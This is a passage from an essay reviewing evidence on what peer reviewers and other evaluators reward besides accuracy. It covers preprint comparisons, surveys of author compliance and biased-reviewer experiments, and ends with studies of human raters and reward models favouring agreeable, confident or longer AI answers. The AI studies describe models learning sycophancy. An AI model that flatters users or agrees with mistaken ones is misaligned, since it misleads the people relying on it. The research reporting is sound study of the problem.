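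Automated comparisons cover far more papers. Akbaritabar, Stephen and Squazzoni (2021), in *A study of referencing changes in preprint-publication pairs across multiple fields*, matched 6,024 preprints with their published versions and found that 90% of references stayed the same and 8% were new. According to Times Higher Education's *Preprints ‘largely unchanged’ by peer review, even during Covid*, researchers who did a similar comparison of about 18,000 biology preprints traced most changes to typesetting, journal style and added supplementary material. Stephen (2021), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, compared word frequencies in 40 papers, mostly on public health, psychology and peer review, with those in their preprints. He found that 95% of the full texts had a similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

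Measures like these miss small changes that matter. "The drug outperformed surgery" and "surgery outperformed the drug" are identical by word count. The measures also can't show whether a rewritten passage is more accurate. Akbaritabar and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons, of 38 articles in organisational studies and 30 in sociology, in which the theoretical framing changed most and the methods hardly changed. The articles' authors kept their results and revised their account of what the results meant. The new framing may well have been better, but if the same data fit both framings, the choice between them can depend more on the referee's taste.

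### How often the conclusions change

People have to read both versions to catch changes in meaning. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and journal abstracts of 184 papers that had been posted on bioRxiv or medRxiv, two large preprint servers for biology and medicine, and had appeared in journals by the end of April 2020. Four annotators marked each meaningful change and graded how far it altered a main conclusion. They counted a change as major if the conclusion became a different one, and as minor if it was only adjusted, strengthened or softened.

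The conclusions underwent a major change in 17.2% of the Covid-19 papers (15 of 87) and 7.2% of the others (7 of 97). In one case, the published conclusion contradicted the preprint. More than half of the abstracts had only minor changes, which made some claims stronger and others weaker, often within the same abstract. The annotators also found that some abstracts with major changes differed in only a few words, while some heavily reworded abstracts kept the same meaning.

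Referees did not necessarily cause these changes. The published Covid-19 papers often had larger samples than the preprints, and new data can change a conclusion without prompting from a referee. Authors also revise because of colleagues' comments or their own second thoughts. Some preprints had already incorporated referees' comments. In a survey of bioRxiv authors, 86% had posted before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal, but a minority had not. Brierley and colleagues state that they did not measure the effect of peer review.

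Their sample also over-represents papers that were published quickly. Only 4% of the Covid-19 preprints and 3% of the others had been published in a journal by the cut-off date. Among the papers on other subjects, the median time to publication was 78 days for those with no meaningful change and 113 days for those with minor changes. A sample that included slower papers would probably show more revision.

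The comparison also doesn't show which version was right. The 22 papers with major changes would make a good test of peer review, because later research has probably settled some of the questions they addressed. Someone would have to check each paper's conclusions from before and after review against that research, which the annotators did not set out to do.

### Which way referees push claims

In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) could link changes to particular requests because they used BioMed Central medical journals that publish every submitted version of a paper, along with the referees' reports and the authors' replies. They studied 93 reports of randomised trials, experiments in which chance decides which treatment each patient gets. Working in pairs, the researchers compared the first and last versions against CONSORT,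 a standard checklist for trial reports. They then read the referees' requests and judged whether each had helped or harmed the reporting.

Referees asked for fairly few changes, and most of them helped. At referees' request, the authors toned down a conclusion to match the results in 27 papers and inflated one beyond the results in three. A reward model trained on these referees' feedback would have tended to reward corrected conclusions over inflated ones.

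Hopewell and colleagues compared each conclusion with the trial's own results rather than relying on whether the referee was satisfied, so this is better evidence about accuracy than most before-and-after studies offer. But they worked from the manuscripts, not the patients' data, and they left clinical questions aside because those would have required specialists in each disease.

Authors also didn't always correct the abstract, which is the part of a paper that most people read. They changed the conclusion in 30 papers but the abstract's conclusion in only 15, so at least half of the papers with a revised conclusion left the abstract's conclusion unchanged. Some of those abstracts may already have been accurate, but a referee who checks only the discussion could approve a paper whose abstract still overclaims.

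Referees were much worse at noticing what was missing. For four checklist items, the table shows how many papers omitted the item from both versions and how many added it during review.

| Item in the trial report | Still missing after review | Added during review | Share of gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 35 | 11 | 24% |
| How staff were prevented from foreseeing the next assignment | 50 | 9 | 15% |
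| Whether the trial was blinded | 46 | 11 | 19% |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 32 | 9 | 22% |

These papers had all won approval and appeared in print despite the gaps.

A larger comparison suggests that referees add caution to some manuscripts but not others. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) used software to compare the discussion sections of 446 trial reports before and after review. The reports all appeared in 2015 in *BMJ Open* or one of 27 BioMed Central journals. The average number of sentences mentioning a limitation rose 56%, from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that had mentioned none, 63 mentioned at least one after review. A third of the published papers still mentioned none.

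The software also counted hedges, words such as "may" and "suggest" that make a claim more tentative. These rose from 2.06% to 2.13% of words, or about one extra hedge in every 1,400 words. Keserlioglu and colleagues read the two most extreme cases closely and found that referees had asked authors both to tone claims down and to sound less speculative. Such opposing requests could leave the average nearly unchanged.

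This finding is compatible with the 27 toned-down conclusions. If three papers in ten gained a single hedge in a discussion of 1,000 words, the average would rise by 0.03 percentage points, less than the rise the software detected. Rewording the sentence that states the conclusion can matter a great deal to readers but barely change the average for the whole discussion. Tony Ross-Hellauer, an information scientist, told Chemistry World that the software also counts hedges in sentences that make no claim about the study.

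The rise in admitted limitations is clearer, though its size is uncertain. Adjusting for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' command of English lowers the estimated gain from 1.39 sentences to 0.62, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Those characteristics are the same for both versions of a paper, so they can't explain why the later version admits more limitations. But the change in the estimate is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. Sven Hug, who studies research evaluation at the University of Zurich, pointed out to Chemistry World that the comparison can't establish whether authors added the sentences to satisfy referees.

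Adding a limitation may also be an easy way to satisfy a referee. For example, if a referee objects that a trial was too short, the authors can add a sentence conceding this without changing their claim that the treatment works. The paper then discloses the weakness, but readers who skip to the conclusion won't see it.

### Which requests authors grant

The clearest harm that Hopewell and colleagues found came from extra analyses. Referees requested or recommended them in 20 of the 93 manuscripts, and authors added them in 19. In 15 cases, the new analyses were not in the original plan and the published paper did not say so. They included *subgroup analyses*, which repeat the main comparison within one set of patients, such as women or people over 65.

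Unplanned analyses produce false findings by chance. If a treatment does nothing and the authors test it in ten separate subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. A reader who knows that the authors ran the tests at a referee's request, after seeing the data, can treat a surprising result with suspicion. If the paper doesn't disclose this, the same result looks like something the trial was designed to test. The referee may have asked a good question, and one sentence of disclosure would have removed most of the harm. In a later survey by Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, trial authors described the same pattern, and about half of those who had added analyses said they did so to avoid rejection.

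Authors in other fields are less obliging. Stephen sorted 1,430 comments from referees and editors on the 40 papers and checked what the authors did about each. Leaving out praise, authors changed the manuscript in response to 82% of comments, but the rate depended heavily on what the comment asked for:

| What the comment asked for or identified | Comments | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of limitations | 37 | 97% |
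| Rewording | 113 | 94% |
| A problem with the methodology | 31 | 52% |
| Additional literature | 69 | 45% |
| Alternative or additional analyses | 43 | 37% |

Authors nearly always agreed to changes that took a few minutes and often resisted those that would have meant redoing the work. Their resistance isn't necessarily bad, because they usually gave the referee a reason when they declined a new analysis or left a criticised method alone, and sometimes the referee will have been wrong. Still, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that the research improved, because the changes they agreed to were largely rewording, clarification and added detail.

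Authors added the extra analyses almost every time in the trial reports, and the contrast with Stephen's sample may come from the kind of requests they received. A subgroup analysis takes an afternoon, whereas some of the requests in Stephen's sample involved different variables or statistical methods. Both samples are small, and Stephen coded all the comments alone. Both also come largely from the same publisher's journals, where referees may ask for less because their reports are public.

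Stephen also identified 13 requests to cite the referee's own work. Authors granted seven of these (54%), compared with 43% of other suggested references. The difference means little with so few cases, but it is in the direction one would expect from Barnett's much larger study of citation requests.

### When someone rates both versions

Some researchers ask people to judge whether the later version is better. Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues, in *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication*, started with 2,756 research articles submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. They traced 1,360 to publication, 201 in that journal and 1,159 in 437 others after rejection there. For the randomised trials, masked physicians compared the submitted and published abstracts on the trial's design, primary outcome, adverse events and conclusion. Each substantive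 change earned a point for whichever version it favoured.

Among trials published in the five general medical journals with the highest impact factors, 72.1% of abstracts improved on at least one point, compared with 48.3% in the other journals. The gap was widest for conclusions, at 48% against 27%. These effects are larger than the description of the versions as "very similar" would suggest. Abstracts whose wording changed more also tended to improve more.

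The leading journals may edit better, since they have more staff and can insist on changes. But they also choose different papers, whose abstracts may have more or less room to improve. The study team consisted of editors and editorial fellows at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of the five leading journals. Even when masking hides which version is which, a house style can remain visible, and physicians who are used to that style may find it clearer. Their familiarity is less likely to affect judgements about whether an abstract reports adverse events than judgements about whether its conclusion reads well.

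The largest set of ratings comes from *eLife*, a life sciences journal that publishes the articles it sends for review alongside a public assessment by the editors and reviewers. Authors then decide whether to revise and when to declare the article final. Adamson compared the first and final assessments of 2,051 articles in *The eLife Model*. Editors and reviewers rate the strength of the evidence on a scale of inadequate, incomplete, solid, convincing, compelling and exceptional. The rating rose for 43.8% of articles, stayed the same for 53.7% and fell for 2.4%. Of the 516 articles first rated inadequate or incomplete, 77% moved up.

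Adamson, who works for the journal, takes this as a sign that authors are addressing reviewers' concerns and strengthening weak articles, which is probably true in many cases. But the editors and reviewers who asked for the changes normally also assess the revised article, so the second rating measures their approval as well as the quality of the evidence. The published figures would look the same whether a reviewer raised the rating for a good reason, such as getting a missing control experiment they had asked for, or because they got a favourite analysis of little value.

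The reviewers' ratings of importance suggest that they were doing more than rewarding obedience. These ratings rose for only 20.3% of articles, whereas general goodwill towards cooperative authors should have raised the ratings for both importance and strength of evidence. Adamson explains the difference by arguing that new experiments would strengthen the evidence without making the question more important. This argument isn't decisive, because reviewers may have raised whichever rating their comments had been about.

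The scale exaggerates the recovery of weak articles because an article rated inadequate can't fall, while one rated compelling can rise only one step. Some low first ratings will also have been too harsh, and a second look would correct those even if the authors had changed nothing. The analysis leaves out 516 articles that had no final version by the end of 2025, some of which may have authors who couldn't fix the problems or had lost interest. It also excludes another 351 because the editors had used more than one term for the evidence.

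A fairer test would give both versions to people who had no part in the review and don't know which came first. Goodman and colleagues ran such a masked comparison at *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1994. According to Stephen's summary, review and editing modestly improved the manuscripts' scores on a quality checklist, especially for how authors discussed the certainty and generality of their results.

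A second evaluator's view would still be an opinion, and other common measures of a paper's success don't track accuracy any better. *The impact of peer review on the contribution potential of scientific papers* (Matsui et al., 2021) linked the review histories of nearly 5,000 papers to their later citations, readers and online attention. A false but exciting result can attract all three. Replication would be a better standard, but it can show whether referees moved a paper towards the truth only if the paper's conclusion changed during review, which happens in a minority of cases. If the conclusion stayed the same, a failed replication counts equally against both versions.

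### Statistical results and rejected papers

Most of these comparisons include only published papers, which hides the effect of selection. Suppose a journal receives 50 bold papers and 50 cautious ones, accepts 30 of the bold and 10 of the cautious, and asks for no revisions. Comparing the accepted papers before and after review would show no change, even though bold papers made up half of the submissions and three-quarters of the published papers.

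Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, avoided this problem by obtaining rejected manuscripts as well. They studied papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* from 2013 to 2018. The journal publishes economics research and accepts 6% of submissions. They recorded 20,206 test statistics from the main tables of 171 papers rejected without review, 210 papers rejected after review, and the first and final drafts of 162 accepted papers.

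A test statistic determines a *p-value*, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Economists conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and often give some credit to one below 0.10. If nobody cared about these thresholds, p-values would not pile up just below them. A pile-up suggests either that someone has filtered out results with p-values above the threshold or that authors have tried different analyses until the p-value fell below it, a practice called *p-hacking*.

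If referees were pressing authors for significant results, the pile-up of results just past the 5% threshold should grow between the first draft and the last. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign of this. Among results close to the threshold, the share on the significant side was about 3 percentage points lower in the final drafts, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect in either direction. Brodeur and colleagues also recorded only the main results, but authors often respond to referees by adding robustness checks and supplementary analyses. In the trial reports, most of the harm was in additions of this kind.

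Editors and referees selected papers differently. Papers that editors rejected without review had more results just inside the 10% significance threshold than papers sent to referees, so editors were, if anything, filtering out marginal findings. But results near the 5% threshold were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to be significant in papers that referees recommended than in papers they wanted to reject, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The recommended papers may also have had other merits. Over the whole review process, accepted and rejected papers differed by about one point or less near either threshold, again with a margin of error of about 8 points.

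The pile-up near the 5% significance threshold was already present when the papers were submitted. Rounding accounts for some of it. For example, a coefficient reported as 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a ratio of 2, just past the threshold of 1.96, even if the unrounded ratio was below it. After a correction for rounding, most of the formal tests no longer detected p-hacking, but the distribution kept its overall shape, including the hump near the threshold.

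Referees may still be partly responsible for that hump. Some of the papers had already been reviewed at other journals, and their authors may have changed the results in response. Authors also know what referees tend to like before they submit. About 30% of the economists Brodeur and colleagues surveyed had stopped a study or held back a paper in the previous five years after finding no effect. A comparison that begins with the submitted manuscript can't detect either influence, because authors would already have adapted to referees before submitting it.

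## What authors say they changed against their judgement

Several researchers have asked authors whether they believed in the changes they made during review. Bedeian's *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline* drew on a 2003 survey of 173 lead authors whose articles had appeared in two management journals between 1999 and 2001. Of these authors, 38.7% believed that recommended revisions reflected an editor's or referee's personal preferences, and nearly 25% had placated a referee or editor by making changes they felt were incorrect. Bedeian gives these percentages without the wording of the questions or the number of authors who declined to take part.

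Bradley (1982), in *Editorial overkill*, counted how often authors had to revise the regular articles that three respected journals in psychology, economics and statistics published from 1972 to 1980. The rates ran from 68% to 99%. Bradley called this "coerced revision" and argued that it let reviewers enforce conformity to their views with little accountability. But a high revision rate shows only that reviewers had the opportunity to do this, because it includes authors who gladly fixed a miscalculation as well as those who gave in.

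### An error or a disagreement

Frédérique Bordignon, a research integrity officer at the École des Ponts in France, contacted 50,000 chemists who had each been the corresponding author of at least two recent papers in American Chemical Society or Royal Society of Chemistry journals. About 2% replied, according to Chemistry World. Bordignon asked whether pressure from reviewers had ever led them to alter a paper in a way they believed was "incorrect (i.e. introducing an error)". Of the 982 respondents, 22% said yes, a figure close to Bedeian's. The survey made headlines in 2025, including one in Chemical & Engineering News about chemists deliberately adding errors to their papers.

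Too few people replied for the percentage to describe chemists in general, as Bordignon acknowledges in the abstract of *On and off-the-record correction practices* (2025). About 216 people said yes. The true rate among the 50,000 could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of those who didn't reply had done the same, to over 98%, if all of them had. The word "ever" also raises the figure, because a chemist with a hundred papers could truthfully say yes over one sentence.

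Jeremy Yoder, a biologist, made a different objection in the blog post *No, peer reviewers have not forced 22 percent of chemists to add errors*. An author may think a change is incorrect only because the referees interpret the results differently, and the editor may side with the referees because they are right. Bordignon's question covers both this case and that of an author who knowingly writes something false, but the abstract mentions only the second, describing changes that were "clearly wrong".

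Yoder has made changes that seemed incorrect, on points with no clear factual answer, such as the design of figures, the use of technical terms, how confidently to describe a statistical result, and even which conclusions the data allowed. Experts can also reasonably disagree about methods. Frequentist and Bayesian statistics often give the same qualitative answer, and which one a researcher trusts can come down to taste. So can the choice between a detailed simulation and a simpler mathematical model, or the choice of which promising stretches of DNA to study further. Yoder thinks peer review is valuable to authors mainly because referees can be right when the author is sure they are wrong. An author who remains unconvinced can try another journal, but has to start review again. Yoder adds that an inflated number helps politicians who want to discredit science. That is a good reason to be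 careful with the number, but it doesn't affect whether the number is right.

"I.e." means "that is", so a chemist who read the question closely would have said yes only if the change was an error. Nobody knows how many read it that way. Jennifer Byrne, a molecular oncologist at the University of Sydney, told Chemistry World that reviewers may have been right in some of these cases but that this was unlikely to explain all of them. I think the evidence supports about that much. Yoder's objection refutes the headline, but it would have to account for all 216 answers to show that the problem doesn't exist.

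The same objection applies to Bedeian's figure, and in one respect more strongly, because "changes they felt were incorrect" need not refer to errors. Disputes in management research are often about theory, and an author who had to describe a finding in a rival school's vocabulary might well call the change incorrect. The 38.7% is even weaker evidence of bad advice, because it records what authors suspected about other people's motives. However, Yoder's argument does not refute the authors' stated reason for changing the text, which was to placate someone who had not convinced them. It is also unsafe to assume that the referee usually knew better, since 36.6% of the authors in Bedeian's survey admitted to having reviewed a manuscript they felt incompetent to judge.

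### Disagreeing with a request and expecting harm from it

Shibayama and Baba (2014), in *Dishonest Conformity In Peer Review*, asked authors whether they disagreed with an instruction and, separately, whether they thought following it would harm the paper. They mailed a questionnaire to heads of life science laboratories at Japanese national universities, and 358 (46.4%) replied. Respondents who in the past year had received an instruction that contradicted their scientific belief described one such case, the most serious if there were several. The last two counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

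| Authors | Number |
|---|---|
| Had a paper that needed revision in the past year | 284 |
| Received an instruction that contradicted their scientific belief | 136 |
| Followed it | about 86 |
| Followed it while expecting harm to the paper's scientific value | about 10 |

About 30% of the authors who had a paper to revise acted against their scientific belief, but only about 3% did so expecting it to make the paper worse. Among the 136 who disagreed with an instruction, 45% thought full compliance would improve the paper, 40% thought it would make no difference and 15% thought it would do harm. Most of the instructions involved adding data or experiments, and an author can think an experiment rests on a mistaken idea and still expect it to strengthen the paper. About half of the authors also accepted some responsibility for the dispute, for example for writing unclearly.

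The 3% may be too low, because the question about scientific value referred to following the revision instructions "completely". Some authors may have rated the referee's comments as a whole, with one bad demand among several useful ones.

The survey also shows that sampling only published authors can overstate compliance. Of the authors who followed the disputed instruction, 93% published in the journal that had given it, compared with 52% of those who didn't. At these rates, 63% compliance among all authors who faced such an instruction becomes 75% among those the journal published. Bedeian sampled only published authors, so that sample probably contains too many who complied.

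### When fear of rejection improves a paper

An author can make a change only to avoid rejection and still end up with a more accurate paper. In a 2018 survey, Hopewell and colleagues asked authors from 893 randomised trials in 18 high-impact medical journals what changes editors and referees had requested, whether they had complied and why. Of the 258 who responded (29%), 60 had been asked to modify their overall conclusion, 53 of them to make it more cautious. Most complied. Of the 60, 48% gave avoiding rejection as a main motive and 53% gave improving the report.

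The researchers were especially concerned about the *primary outcome*, the result that a trial's plan names in advance as its main test. Switching it after seeing the data can make a failed trial look like a success. Only eight authors reported being asked to change or clarify it, and their comments show that only two were asked for a real change. One reviewer wanted to replace the average severity of depression during the trial with severity at the end of treatment. Both authors successfully argued against the changes.

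More troublingly, editors or referees asked 94 authors for additional analyses. Of these authors, 83 complied, and 72 of the published articles included no statement that the analyses were outside the original plan.

The surveyed authors rated the quality of review at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but a leading journal had just accepted their work, and Hopewell and colleagues concede that this may make the results too favourable. They didn't ask whether authors had made changes they thought were wrong, so the survey can't confirm or refute the figures from management and chemistry.

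### Requests that benefit the evaluator

Outsiders usually struggle to tell whether a referee's request comes from expertise or from taste. Requests for citations can be easier to judge, because the evaluator sometimes has an obvious interest in them. Shibayama and Baba cite a 2012 study in which Wilhite and Fong found that social science editors often coerced authors into adding citations that would improve the editors' own citation scores. Editors benefit because a journal's standing depends heavily on its Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles. Stuart Macdonald, the general editor of *Prometheus*, which published Shibayama and Baba's study, wrote that top social science journals customarily require a certain level of citations to their own papers before accepting an article, but he gave no figures for how many do.

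An author who adds an irrelevant citation to get a paper accepted is plainly complying for approval. The damage to accuracy is usually small, because the citation misleads readers about which earlier work mattered but leaves the data and the conclusion unchanged. An author who agrees to add a reference might still refuse to change a finding, so the frequency of coerced citations is a poor guide to the frequency of coerced conclusions.

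### Frey's argument about the veto

The economist Bruno Frey turned such complaints into a general argument in *Publishing as prostitution?* (2003). Academics need publications in refereed journals to keep their careers. Referees are anonymous and, in most journals, effectively hold a veto. Authors who disagree with a demand must therefore comply or risk their livelihoods. Frey called compliance "intellectual prostitution", which he defined as acting against one's convictions for a reward, and argued that most people who refuse can't enter academia or have to leave it. If so, surveys of working academics leave out most of those who refused.

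Frey proposed that the editor alone should decide whether a paper is worth publishing, and that referees should offer only suggestions, which the author could ignore. *On property rights and incentives in academic publishing* defends a related "as is" policy, under which a journal accepts or rejects a manuscript without demanding revisions, along with more accountability for referees. These proposals have the same drawback as Prendergast's suggestion that firms give up incentive pay. They would protect authors from bad demands, but under them, some of the trial authors who toned down a conclusion to avoid rejection might have left it unchanged. Authors could also still tailor a manuscript to the editor's tastes before submitting it.

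In the Japanese survey, the veto appears weaker than Frey supposed. About 26 authors resubmitted to the same journal without following the disputed instruction. Journals accepted 70% of these revisions, asked for another round on 12% and rejected 18%. Most of the authors who changed journals left without finding out how the editor would respond to a refusal, so the gap between 93% and 52% in eventual publication may overstate the penalty for refusing. The numbers are small, though, and authors with the strongest arguments were probably the most willing to refuse.

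Other results from the survey fit Frey's account better. Shibayama and Baba found that compliance was more common among associate professors than full professors and among authors with more competitors, as one would expect if authors comply because they depend on publication. The difference between the ranks was significant only at the 10% level, and junior scientists may also comply because they are less sure of their own claims.

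Macdonald recalls that one of the referees for Shibayama and Baba's paper objected that following peer reviewers' advice could not be dishonest, because a referee speaks for the consensus of the discipline. Shibayama and Baba accept that an author's belief may be false, but they consider it dishonest to publish something one doesn't believe, even if it is true. It is also doubtful that referees represent a consensus when only two or three read a paper. Bedeian cites studies in which agreement between referees ranged from 0.19 to 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although some of the disagreement arises because referees make valid points about different parts of a paper.

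Siemroth (2024), in *Economics peer review*, lists Frey among the economists who think the system works badly, but holds that most referees and editors do a great job. Siemroth therefore proposes narrower changes, including conflict-of-interest rules for referees and payment for prompt reports. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) attacked Frey's conduct, pointing out that Frey had published virtually the same paper twice, two years apart and under different titles, without referring to the first in the second. The two papers should therefore count as one statement of the argument, but the duplication doesn't make the argument wrong.

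The surveys show that some authors comply with requests they disagree with, but they can't show whether the papers became less accurate, because the only account of each dispute comes from the author who gave in. Bordignon's survey was anonymous, according to the record of *Data for "On and off-the-record correction practices"* (2025), which made it safer to admit to an error but leaves no way to find the papers and check. Researchers could instead ask authors to identify the disputed passage and have specialists judge both versions without knowing which the referee preferred. Without such a check, Bedeian's 25% is equally consistent with referees mostly correcting authors' mistakes or mostly introducing new ones.

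## What evaluators reward besides accuracy

To test what evaluators reward, researchers prepare versions of the same work that differ in one feature, give them to different evaluators and compare the verdicts. If the feature has no bearing on accuracy and the verdicts still differ, the evaluators were rewarding something besides accuracy. This method doesn't rely on an author's word that a referee was wrong.

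### Referees and welcome results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. It described an invented experiment on whether giving preschool children prizes for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behaviourists at the time almost all denied that it did. Every copy had the same introduction and methods. The results supported the behaviourists in one version and contradicted them in another. A third group of reviewers saw no results, and two more groups saw ambiguous results with a discussion slanted one way or the other. The 67 reviewers who replied gave ratings from 0 to 6:

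| Version | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results support the reviewer's school | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradict it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

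The last column shows how many reviewers pointed out an accidental error in the methods section, which said that the experimenters had divided eight children into threes, an impossible split. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with welcome results mentioned it, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome ones. One reviewer with welcome results found "little to criticize" and called the design "quite adequate", while one with unwelcome results saw so many problems that it was "difficult to decide where to begin".

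A reviewer with good reason to believe a theory is right to suspect a mistake when an experiment contradicts it, so checking that paper more closely is not in itself prejudice. But this suspicion is a weaker justification for giving lower ratings to methods that were word for word the same, and checking unwelcome results more closely lets mistakes survive in the papers that reviewers like. The groups were small, though, and the methods ratings differed significantly only in the planned comparisons, not across all five groups. The slant of the discussion had no detectable effect, so the reviewers were probably responding to the data rather than to how the author described it.

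Seth Leopold and colleagues later tested a broader preference, for studies that find a difference between treatments. They randomly assigned reviewers for two orthopaedic journals to one of two versions of an invented clinical trial, and 210 of 238 returned a review. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read that the treatments did equally well. Reviewers of the positive version also rated the identical methods higher (8.24 points versus 7.53) and caught fewer of the deliberately planted errors (an average of 0.41 versus 0.85). Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the findings caused a stir when Leopold presented them at a congress on peer review.

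The preference for positive results looks weaker in other studies. Discover reported that a later experiment with a dummy psychology submission found smaller effects, although the reviewers may have been unusually alert to publication bias. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions and found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. In the orthopaedic trial, the odds of a favourable recommendation were nine times as high. The two figures measure different things, since editors can overrule referees and real papers differ in much besides their results. The contrast still suggests that a preference that is strong when papers differ only in their results may decide few cases among real submissions.

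### People who rate AI answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference for agreement in ratings of AI answers. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

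Those answers differed in many ways at once, so Sharma and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with 266 misconceptions. For each, they generated a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception, chosen as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and another answer correcting it and explaining why it was wrong. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, scoring the endorsement higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time, so this model's scores depended on elaboration as well as truth.

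In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models the same requests with a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. For a sample of the answers, they compared the factual errors that crowdworkers marked with the errors they found themselves. Crowdworkers missed more errors in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than the models' ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers weren't neutral judges, but their count would have to be badly wrong to reverse the pattern.

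The same crowdworkers let one fault in an answer affect how they judged other faults, much as Mahoney's reviewers had. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, though there was no reason for it to contain more. Across the tone experiment, assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, but we can't tell from this which caused the other, since a good answer may sound more assured.

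Presentation can affect which output people prefer even when they see no difference in accuracy. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a person's and an AI system's comments on individual sentences. When asked to choose between the two sets of comments, 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute this difference to style and structure.

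More recent work has revised the finding about agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade three datasets of human preferences for how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair than the less agreeable one.

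| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User is right about a fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User is wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits the first and third datasets better than the second, Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most when users were wrong about how to treat other people. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the result also fits the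 conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when people rate replies to themselves. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the slices cover different kinds of claim.

Even if raters reward agreement only when it is correct, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong. This can happen when most users in the data are right. It could be one source of the tilt towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues found on 30 to 40% of their prompts.

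### Reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, four of them near the top of a standard benchmark and one older. To test for a length bias, they paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct one, which was either short or padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model without the bias would favour the correct answer equally often in both cases. The older model favoured it much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models, trained on data chosen to remove this preference, showed the opposite bias. They favoured the correct answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

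All five models favored confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues had found people do. Each generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers put that phrase in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them fell by an average of 22.6%. Scores also depended on the correct option's position in a list and correlated weakly with how typical the wording was of particular language models.

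To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time, nearly as often as the old one.

They then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, $h$, from which it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these vectors over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $p$ that represents length. Scaling $p$ to length 1, they replaced $h$ with

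$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

which deletes whatever part of the vector lies along that direction. The same procedure works for any feature that researchers can switch on and off in otherwise identical answers.

The correction greatly reduced the biases for length and hedging, and reduced the position bias in three of the models, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It did not work for the bias toward agreeing with users, because every reduction in siding with mistaken users also reduced siding with correct ones or did other damage. This would be expected if preference data mostly reward agreement with users who are right, since the useful and harmful signals would then be nearly the same. Fein and colleagues also consider sensitivity to particular models' styles too complex for this kind of correction.

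### LLM judges and familiar text

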